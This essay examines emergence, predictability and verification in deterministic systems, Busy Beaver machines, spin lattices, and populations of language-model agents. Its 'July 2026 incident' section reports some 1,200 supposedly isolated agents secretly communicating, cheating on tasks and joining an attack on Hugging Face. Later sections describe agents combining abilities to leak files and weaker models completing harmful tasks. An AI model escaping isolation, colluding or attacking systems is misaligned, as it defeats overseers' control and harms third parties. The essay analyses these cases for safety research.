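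For a deterministic system with finitely many states, the answer to both questions is yes. There are only finitely many ways to group the states, so a complete list of them exists. Like the closed board in Life, the system must also eventually repeat itself, so someone can run it until the first repeat and write down which variables the predictions required at each step. Later predictions will require no others.

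In an infinite system, both can fail. An infinite row of bits has more possible groupings than an infinite list can hold. Palessandro cautions that this proves little, since most of these groupings have no physical meaning.

His other result concerns an infinite row of bits, g0, g1, g2 and so on, in which only g0 is visible. The hidden bits never change, but at each step a controller may copy one of them into g0. Predicting g0 requires knowing the hidden bits that the controller is about to copy, so the complete vocabulary is the list of bits. If the controller copies them in order, it is obvious when each one will affect g0.

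Suppose instead that the controller runs every possible program, one step at a time in rotation, so that each keeps advancing. When program n halts, the controller copies bit n. That bit therefore matters at some time if and only if program n halts, and no algorithm can determine for every n whether program n halts.

The model shows that it can be undecidable which variables will matter in a system, even if its states are fixed, its laws are known and its vocabulary is complete. This result is weaker than Kauffman's claim, because he denies that anyone could write down the vocabulary. The model also needs infinitely many bits and a controller with unlimited memory. If the biosphere is a closed, deterministic system with finitely many states, Palessandro's finite result applies to it.

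Palessandro adds that a finite system may still be "operationally unprestatable" if the search needs more time, memory or energy than anyone has. Listing every grouping of states soon becomes impossible, as it does for blocks of cells in an automaton. The states of nine switches can be divided into two classes in about 7 × 10^153 ways, though almost all of these divisions are as arbitrary as those in the infinite case.

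### Busy Beavers

Some very short programs run for an extremely long time before they stop. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this into a game played with Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A machine's "states" are the settings of its control unit, each with its own rules, and don't include the tape's contents. Radó asked how many steps a machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, can take on a blank tape before it halts. This maximum is called S(n), and a machine that reaches it is called a Busy Beaver.

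No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, running a machine for S(n) steps would show whether it halts, because a machine still running after that would never stop.

Individual values can still be found. The first three are 1, 6 and 21. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady later proved that S(4) is 107. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, the length of the longest five-state run then known. An online group of mostly amateur mathematicians completed the proof in 2024, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

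There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The group reduced these to about 181 million by leaving out redundant ones. Its programs then proved whether each remaining machine halts, except for thirteen that needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen behaves chaotically for more than 5.4 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat. No computer could run it for that long, but the group proved that it never halts. The proof-checking program Coq verified the whole argument, and according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating it for a second checker, Lean, in July 2026.

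For six states, only a lower bound is known, and it is too large to write in ordinary notation. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains it using towers of exponents. A tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), equals 65,536. The value of a tower of 65,536 2s is then the height of another tower of 2s. S(6) is greater than the value of that last tower, written 2↑↑↑5. A contributor known as mxdys found the machine that gives this bound in June 2025, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed it as the record holder in autumn 2026.

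No physical device could carry out this run. A six-state machine with L cells of tape has at most 6 × L × 2^L complete states, counting the state of the control unit, its position on the tape and the symbols. A run that halts can't repeat a complete state, so the number of cells must be at least roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. Taking the logarithm removes only one 2 from the tower, so a tape made from all the matter in the observable universe would still be far too short.

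Yet mathematicians know that the machine halts and roughly how long it takes. They use programs that prove a rule for what a machine does over many steps, then apply the rule instead of simulating each step. It can therefore be feasible to derive a result even when the simulation is physically impossible.

No method so far has settled whether certain other six-state machines halt. One of them, called Antihydra, amounts to a simple calculation that starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, to get 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This almost certainly never happens, because odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, but nobody has proved it. Quanta Magazine says that the question is closely related to the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. On 30 October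 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,303 six-state machines that nobody had yet shown to either halt or run forever.

A grid of spins can encode the machine that looks for a contradiction in set theory, and that machine needs only 748 states. If the axioms are consistent, the value of S(748) can't be proved from them, even though it is a finite number. The infinite part is the behavior of the machines that never halt, because a proof that one runs forever has to cover infinitely many steps. On a finite tape, each of these machines would halt, reach the end of the tape or repeat an earlier configuration, so the question would be decidable.

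### A lattice that changes at a threshold size

Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2015), in *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions*, used Busy Beavers to design materials that change character when they reach a certain size. Their models are square lattices of quantum spins with the same short-range interactions everywhere. Up to a threshold size, the ground state is entirely classical, with a definite value for each spin. In any larger lattice, the ground state is that of the toric code, a highly entangled system that Alexei Kitaev devised for storing quantum information. The threshold depends on how many basic values each spin can take:

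| Values per spin | Largest classical lattice, in spins per side |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | 3.3 × 10^7 |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10^36534 |

The spins can form either a classical pattern of tiles or the toric code, and mixing the two adds energy. The pattern has the lower energy as long as it fits together perfectly. With seven values per spin, the tiles follow cycles of 3, 4 and 7, and the interactions raise the energy of the arrangement in which all three cycles end together. This arrangement occurs once every 84 tiles, so a larger lattice must contain it, and the toric code then has the lower energy.

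With nine or ten values, the tiles record the run of a Turing machine with five or six states, and the pattern breaks down when the machine halts. The threshold is at least S(n)/√2 for a machine with n states, which for five states is 47,176,870/√2, or about 3.3 × 10^7. The published figure for ten values matches the six-state record at the time, and the 2025 record would raise it to more than (2↑↑↑5)/√2.

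Extending the trend from small samples of increasing size to large ones, as physicists often do, does not work for these lattices, because the spectral gap stays constant right up to the threshold and the strengths of the interactions do not indicate that a change is coming. Someone who tested every lattice of eight-valued spins up to 420 by 420 would get the same answer each time, and it would be wrong for 421 by 421. There is no general rule for how large a sample must be to rule out a later change, because the threshold grows faster than any computable function of the number of values per spin.

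If the spins were 0.3 nanometres apart, roughly the spacing of atoms in a solid, the nine-valued lattice would change when it was about a centimetre across. The ten-valued lattice would have to be larger than the observable universe. An infinite ten-valued lattice is a toric code, as the model predicts, but every sample anyone could make would be classical. This is awkward for Gu and colleagues, who rely on infinite models to explain real materials.

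It also shows that undecidability can affect finite systems. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) describes this kind of change with size as, in a sense, the source of the undecidability in its models.

Bausch and colleagues prove that the effect survives small disturbances and low but nonzero temperatures, although they think it is unlikely in the systems that physicists usually simulate. Extrapolating from smaller systems would miss the effect, but it can still be derived. Anyone who knows how the tiles encode counting can find the threshold of 84 by multiplying 3, 4 and 7, and a laptop can run the five-state machine to completion in about a second.

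### Is an infeasible derivation strong emergence?

Some finite problems are infeasible by any method. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in the 1970s that a circuit that can decide whether any formula of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language is true would need at least 10^125 gates. There are finitely many such formulas, and an algorithm can decide them all, but the circuit wouldn't fit in the observable universe even if each gate were the size of a proton.

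A result like this is the best argument for calling infeasibility strong emergence, because neither a better method nor a faster computer would remove the obstacle. If a higher-level property were this hard to calculate, scientists would have to learn about it by observing the whole, as Broad thought chemists had to with silver chloride. They might reasonably say that if nothing in the universe could carry out a derivation, it doesn't exist "in principle" in any sense that matters to them.

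However, nobody has proved a bound like this for a cell, a brain or an economy. The evidence that derivation is infeasible there is mostly that the known methods are too slow, and Radó had similar evidence when he called S(4) hopeless.

Calling a result strongly emergent because it takes too much computing to derive would also separate systems that differ only in size. A laptop can easily count how many of the 65,536 patterns on a four-by-four board in the Game of Life die out, but no known method could do the same for a 20-by-20 board. Strong emergence would then begin somewhere between the two sizes, although the same rule determines the count on both boards. The threshold would depend on how much computing is physically possible, and a better algorithm could mean that the larger count was no longer strongly emergent.

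"Infeasible" is therefore the better word, unless one accepts Landauer's premise, under which the lower level would leave the outcome open. Without that premise, calling the result strongly emergent suggests a gap in the laws of physics, when the only thing missing is enough computing power.

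## Can the behaviour of many interacting learned components be predicted?

A neural network is a finite system of simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called the network's parameters. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Its parameters, its input and any random numbers it uses to choose words together determine what it writes, and a computer can always find the result by running it. The same is true of a group of language models that exchange messages for a limited number of rounds. What such systems do in a limited run is therefore decidable. It is less clear whether anyone can predict what they will do without running them, or whether tests on one network show what many will do together.

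### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as the model grows. With enough training data, the loss is roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16% lower. This "scaling law" predicts a large-scale quantity without using information about any particular connection in the network.

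Particular abilities looked much less regular. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large models have but small ones lack, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, taken from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

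Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose that each answer has four digits and that a model gets each digit right independently of the others. The scores would then correspond to these accuracies:

| Parameters | Whole answers right | Single digits right |
|---|---|---|
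| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The last column rises much more steadily. If accuracy on single digits follows a smooth trend, a forecaster can extrapolate it and raise the result to the fourth power to estimate accuracy on whole answers. But real digits aren't independent, and Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether the explanation covers every case. The jump in whole answers also still matters to anyone who needs correct sums.

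A failure to forecast an ability in this way is closest to a failure to infer a system's behaviour from its parts, though none of the four senses of "derivable" fits exactly. A small model isn't a part of a large one, so the forecaster is extrapolating from one system to another. The failure isn't evidence that the large model's behaviour can't be derived once its parameters are known.

### What would count as emergence in a network

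Krakauer and colleagues think a network shows emergence only if it reorganises internally in a way that allows a shorter description, one that leaves out most of the detail but still predicts what the network does. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows without tracking its molecules. They don't think a sudden improvement or an observer's surprise is enough. Nobody would call it emergence if a failing computer program worked perfectly once someone added its last missing loop.

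They also question the comparison between sudden abilities and phase transitions such as freezing. A physicist can change the temperature of water and leave everything else alone, but the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters with a huge collection of human writing. A model may also have learned an ability directly from that writing, in which case training has in effect programmed it in. They call this "knowledge-in" emergence and contrast it with "knowledge-out" emergence, in which many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour. They accept that knowledge-in emergence exists, in flocks and brains for example, but say that outward behaviour alone can't establish it.

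Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This would be a coarse description of the kind Krakauer and colleagues want, but they consider the evidence incomplete. A later study concluded that the network used something more like a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the board representation produces the network's legal moves.

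They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on another type of network. As networks grow, their error on new examples can fall, rise and then fall again. Simple regression can produce this pattern too, so it is not evidence of emergence by itself. But Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of the networks' connections changed form where the error peaked.

The two uses of "emergence" therefore have nearly opposite implications for prediction. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if nobody could forecast it, whereas for Krakauer and colleagues emergence makes a system easier to predict, because it provides a self-contained level like those in the gas and traffic models. They quote researchers at Anthropic who found that a faithful description of a language model's workings apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If no simpler description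 exists, the model lacks emergence in this second sense, and predicting its behaviour without running it may be infeasible. Krakauer and colleagues admit that they have no theory of which abilities need a reorganisation and which need only a bigger network.

### A population that agrees on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups of LLMs rather than single models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Their experiments, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, used the naming game, a standard way to study how people come to share a word without anyone choosing it for them.

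Each group had 24 agents, all copies of the same language model but with separate memories. At every step a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a shuffled list of ten letters. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its own and its partners' choices from its last five games, and the points it had won or lost. Its instructions didn't mention a wider group, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair.

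With all four models, the whole group still settled on a single name. This happened within 15 rounds for three of the models and took longer for Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 names.

With ten names, a game between two agents has 100 possible outcomes, so an agent can have 100^5 = 10^10 different memories of five games. For 24 agents this gives up to 10^240 combinations, far beyond Davies's limit of 10^120. Yet a simple model with no neural network closely matched how fast the groups reached agreement. In this model, an agent keeps a list of names and says one of them at random. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

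The model treats all names alike, so it predicts that each should win equally often, but in the experiments some won much more often than others. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move. But with the list of ten letters, groups of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 still favoured certain names, even though single agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

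To find the source of this bias, Ashery and colleagues used a version of the game with only two names, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. After one game they chose it 48.7% of the time, and after two games 56.3%. An agent that failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents almost always repeated a name that had just succeeded, so a small early advantage for M grew.

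Ashery and colleagues conclude that the group's bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". This is true of agents with empty memories, but the figures of 85% and 45% also describe single agents with particular memories. With two names there are only 4^5 = 1,024 possible memories of five games, and Ashery and colleagues measured the responses to all of them. Someone could use a table of those responses to simulate the group without running the language model again. Inferring the group's behaviour from single agents fails only if the tests on them cover too few situations, as Bedau said of parts in general. With ten names there are 10^10 possible memories, too many to test one by one, so a forecaster would need to sample them or find a pattern.

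They also tested how many agents it takes to overturn an established name. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name, then introduced a "committed minority" that always chose the other. The tipping point is between 10% and 40% of the group in theoretical models, and was about 25% in an experiment with people. For language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already in use. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48, and the 67% was 16 agents out of 24. The two groups differed in memory length as well as size, so the comparison isn't exact. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

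The theory correctly predicted that a tipping point usually exists but gave little indication of where it would be. The human figure of 25% would have been badly wrong for some of these groups. All the agents in a group were copies of one model and met at random, so groups with mixed models or fixed networks of contacts might behave differently.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Agents in the naming game succeed by doing the same thing, but that usually fails in the game used in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025). Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what they guessed, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too low and all ten agents raise their guesses by 5, it becomes 30 too high. Groups do better if some agents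 change their guesses a lot and others hardly change theirs.

In preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so going from 3 agents to 15 cut the odds by nearly two-thirds. Riedl then ran 600 groups of ten agents, divided equally among three conditions. Agents in the first condition got only the rules. Those in the second also got an invented personality, and those in the third got the rules, a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

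Riedl tested for synergy by checking whether the group's error in one round predicted its error in the next better than the agents' separate guesses did. The Ψ measure of Rosas and colleagues works in the same way. Agents who all react to the same feedback can look coordinated even if they aren't, so he compared the results with those from scrambled versions of the data. One version mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. He also removed trends over time and corrected for short records, which tend to make synergy look larger than it is.

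The corrected measure was above zero in all three conditions, and the combined test across groups was highly significant. However, only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant result on their own, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence therefore supports a slight tendency across hundreds of groups, but it can't show that any particular group was more than a collection of separate agents.

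The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. In groups given it, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error, which they didn't do in the other two conditions. But three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them, so someone who studied the agents in pairs would have seen most of this pattern, which isn't true of Bar-Yam's parity rule. This is again a failure to infer the group's behaviour from its parts, but a mild one, because it affects only an observer who looks at one agent at a time.

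Success rates didn't differ significantly among the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the experiment as an example of how to check whether a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl stresses that he used only one task and that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought.

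### The July 2026 incident

A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit specified security flaws in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

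Running each agent separately could have shown that an agent with an impossible task may look for a way to cheat, but not which joint projects would form, how the work would be divided or how many agents would join. Many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, whereas the rest depended on other agents replying. Testing one agent with prepared messages might have given some warning of how readily it would take part.

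The behaviour of the group therefore couldn't be inferred from agents that were really isolated. But the people running the test also misdescribed the system, because they thought the agents couldn't communicate. They were like someone who measures Broad's two taps without knowing about the shared pipe. One of the investigators describes being surprised in a personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An expert's surprise is good evidence that the usual ways of predicting agents' behaviour are poor, but it doesn't show that better ones are impossible.

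### Equations for teams of agents

Engineers often need only a coarse prediction, such as whether a team will do better than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for an equation that would tell them. In the version they revised in 2026, they tested 260 combinations of nine language models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work:

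- a single agent
- several agents working separately, with their answers simply put together at the end
- several agents under a coordinator
- several agents that debate with each other
- a coordinator combined with some debate

Teams of agents and single agents had the same overall computing budget. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Teams of separate agents did 70% worse at planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last and there is little to divide up. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

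The equation uses 20 fitted numbers to predict a success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, how well one agent does alone, and how much the agents communicate. When Kim and colleagues tested it on combinations they had left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success, compared with 36% for a version that used only the model's ability and the number of agents and tools. The full equation was much better at choosing how to organise the work. It picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases left out, compared with 54% for a method that used only the model's ability and 20% for random guessing.

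Those cases came from the same six sets of tasks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole set, the equation predicted success rates on it poorly. With newer models on a familiar set of web-browsing tasks, its predictions were off by about 8 percentage points on average.

They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once one agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of models and tasks in programming and system administration. But on a set of office tasks, teams that debated averaged 66%, even though single agents already averaged 63%. The term for the rule in their equation was also no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The effect of how well one agent does alone remained significant, which is less surprising, since tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team.

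A simpler formula describes how many turns of reasoning a team of n agents needs:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with about 7 for an agent working alone. It fits the averages well but misses large differences between teams of the same size. For three agents it predicts 24 turns, but teams of three took about 11 when the agents worked separately and about 26 when they debated.

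*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar coordination overhead in teams that build applications. The amount of text each agent processes falls as the team grows to about eight agents, then rises. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, performance peaked at seven agents for a weaker model, while debating teams using a stronger model peaked with fewer. This general pattern seems to recur, but the best team size has to be measured again for each model and kind of work.

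In 2024, Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia fitted a law more like those of physics. Their agents chose between two arbitrary opinions after seeing what the others thought. One number, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, determined whether a group could agree. This number was smaller in larger groups, so each model had a group size beyond which agreement was no longer feasible. In this study, measurements of how agents respond to a group were enough to predict what the group would do.

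### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think successes like these will remain limited. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that engineers could build a machine with human intelligence only if they had an adequate mathematical model of the human mind, and that no such model is possible. Complex systems such as brains and societies keep changing, take in energy from outside and behave differently in different surroundings. Records of their past behaviour are therefore not a representative sample of their future behaviour, so neither equations nor trained networks can predict them well enough. The argument doesn't depend on the number of states. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can infer an adequate model from observations, but allow that physical laws may still determine what happens.

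One reply is that engineers didn't need a model of the brain to build language models that can hold long conversations. Another is that engineers have the exact rule for every part of a group of networks on a computer, which no one has for a brain. If they save the memories and random numbers, they can in principle run the same group again. Whether a model is adequate also depends on the question. The naming-game model can predict how quickly a group will agree, but not which name it will choose.

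The objection is stronger when agents deal with people, markets and live websites, because nobody has exact rules for how those behave. Someone could know every parameter of every network and still not know what the agents will encounter. Landgrebe and Smith would expect the kind of trouble that Kim and colleagues' equation had with unfamiliar tasks, although a better equation might have less.

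## Can many interacting learned components be verified?

Verifying a system means showing that it has a certain property in every case the property covers. Testing checks only the cases someone tries. For example, the property might be that a network gives the same answer for a particular photo when its pixels get slightly lighter or darker. If each of the photo's 150,528 colour values can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, there are about 10^71,820 versions of the photo, too many to test. Researchers can still prove properties like this for some networks, but proving something similar about a group of networks that affect each other is much harder.

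### Proving a property of one network

Many networks consist mostly of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with 0. A verifier takes a whole region of inputs and calculates bounds on each layer's outputs.

Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose, because it allows both units to be at 1 together, which can't happen. There are two ways to tighten it:

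- **Split the region.** If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0, so y is at most 1. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0, and y is again at most 1.
- **Keep track of what the units have in common.** In this range, ReLU(x) is never more than 0.25 away from 0.5x + 0.25, and ReLU(−x) is never more than 0.25 away from −0.5x + 0.25. When we add them, the x terms cancel, so y is within 0.5 of 0.5.

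Many verifiers use shapes called zonotopes to bound a network's outputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the shape for each layer must contain every output the layer can produce. If every point in the final shape has the property being checked, so does the network. A loose shape can't lead to a false proof, but it can keep the verifier from proving a property that holds.

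Splitting can require a lot of computation, because N units can be on or off in up to 2^N combinations. Deciding whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed example is easy to check. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for networks with a single hidden layer, and an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that ReLUs alone are enough for this result.

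The reason is that a small network can encode a logical puzzle. For the condition "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units for each variable can force its value to be 0 or 1, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A fast method for telling whether all these quantities can be zero together would solve any such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the verifiers that scale to large networks therefore usually leave some questions unanswered.

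### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists thirteen tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

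The winner did much better on some sets of problems than on others:

| Type of network | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

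Each aircraft network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2 × 10^90 on/off combinations. Three tools still solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, although earlier methods had needed days for some of them. Parameter count isn't a good guide to difficulty either, since the largest network in the table was easier to verify than the tiny transformers.

Large language models are transformers too, with over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the table. The sentence classifiers come closest to processing language, but they only classify lists of 30 numbers that a language model produced from sentences. The proofs cover the classifiers but not the language model.

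*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next token (a word or part of one) when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. Some certificates were wrong unless the bounds included a large enough safety factor. With a factor of 2, no certificates were wrong for 50 samples, but the method could certify only 40% of the samples at the largest reported changes, compared with 54% for a factor of 1.5.

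Covering every possible prompt would be far harder. Ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 can form about 10^47 sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model and look at its answers may need to try every sequence, but a verifier with a compact description of the allowed inputs may avoid this.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. One of the eight, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, which could be a real success or a bug. The people who chose those problems had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always reported a proof might get full marks.

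### Proving one part at a time

The organisers introduced a format for 2026 that can express properties involving several networks. But a verifier that struggles with one small transformer can't handle hundreds of language models combined into a single network. Engineers usually deal with large systems by assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that each part behaves properly as long as the others do, and then check that each part's guarantee covers what the others assume.

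Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead and an ordinary program controls the brakes. If someone proves that the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres, and that the program stops the car in time whenever the estimate is that accurate, the car will never hit the one in front. Nobody needs to examine every combination of the network's states and the program's. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a method in which the engineer starts from the property the whole system should have and derives what the network must do. A network verifier checks the network, and a proof assistant checks the rest.

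Two parts can even rely on each other. Suppose agent A's next message is a number between 0 and 1 if agent B's last message was, and vice versa. If their first messages are both in this range, all their later ones are too. For 1,200 agents, this method takes at most 1,200 separate proofs, however many states the whole group has.

Often nobody can write down what a learned part should guarantee. For example, "the estimate is within 2 metres" is a statement about photos of real roads, and no one has a formula for which patterns of pixels show a car 40 metres away. In one set of problems in the competition, instead of using real photos, a network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can prove that the two distances nearly agree, but not that the pictures look like real roads.

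Language-model agents are even harder to verify. A designer might want to prove that one agent never persuades another to reveal a password, but this would require a definition of persuasion that covers every possible message. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends explicit interfaces between neural and symbolic components. These should help when agents exchange numbers or choose from a fixed list of actions, but much less when they write to each other in English.

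### Agents that are safe alone

Suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but can't send anything out, and another can send emails but can't read the files. If they can talk to each other, they can leak the files. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that if a forbidden ability requires two others, two agents can have it together even though neither has it alone. The paper concludes that checking each component before combining them gives no formal guarantee that the system is safe, however good the components are.

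This is too strong, because assume-guarantee proofs also check components separately. They work because each proof states what the component may receive from the others. If the proof for the email agent had to assume that it never receives confidential text, an engineer would find that the agent reading the files doesn't guarantee this. The whole group is also easy to check if someone knows which abilities combine to produce others. You start with the abilities the agents have, add any that these make possible, and repeat until nothing changes. With 1,000 possible abilities, this takes at most 1,000 rounds, even though there are 2^1000 sets of abilities. For real agents, nobody has a complete list of these combinations.

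*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, classifies failures in groups of AI agents as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. It also describes seven risk factors, such as network effects and agents' lack of information about each other. One of its case studies is the German petrol market, where Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied pricing software. They had to infer from price patterns which stations were using it. In places with two or three competing stations, they found that profit margins rose only if all the stations adopted the software. A regulator who tested the software at one station might therefore have found nothing wrong.

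Experiments with language models also provide evidence. In 2024 Erik Jones and colleagues combined a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that refuses less often. They gave the strong model only the parts of a task that looked harmless, and completed harmful tasks much more often than with either model alone. The July 2026 incident is less clear evidence, because many of those agents were already looking for ways to cheat on their own.

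Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that even a single agent's safety cannot be verified in general if the agent can run programs on a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a program that does the same thing as a given dangerous program. This result is similar to Rice's theorem. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

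Franco and Gershenson conclude that guardrails, whitelists and certificates can only be imperfect. This applies to any filter that must judge all programs, because it will either let some dangerous ones through or block some harmless ones. But a designer may be willing to block many harmless programs. Restricting an agent to five approved programs makes it much less useful, but its designer then needs to verify only those five and the ways they can interact.

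### Any number of agents

A proof about ten agents may not hold if someone adds an eleventh. In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen considered families of finite systems, with one system for each number of participants. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such family, whether all its systems meet their specification. An algorithm can check any one size, because each system is finite. But one can design a family in which the system with n participants simulates the first n steps of a Turing machine and raises an alarm if the machine halts. Proving that no system raises the alarm then means proving that the machine never halts. The lattices whose properties change at a threshold size are based on much the same idea.

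In some families, however, checking a few participants is enough. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved this in 1995 for rings of identical processes that pass around a token. Suppose a process may use a printer only while it holds the token. If two processes never use the printer at the same time in rings of up to four processes, they never will in a ring of any size. Researchers call this number a cutoff. Four processes are enough because what any two do depends on when the token reaches them, and one process in each gap between them can delay it in the same ways as hundreds could.

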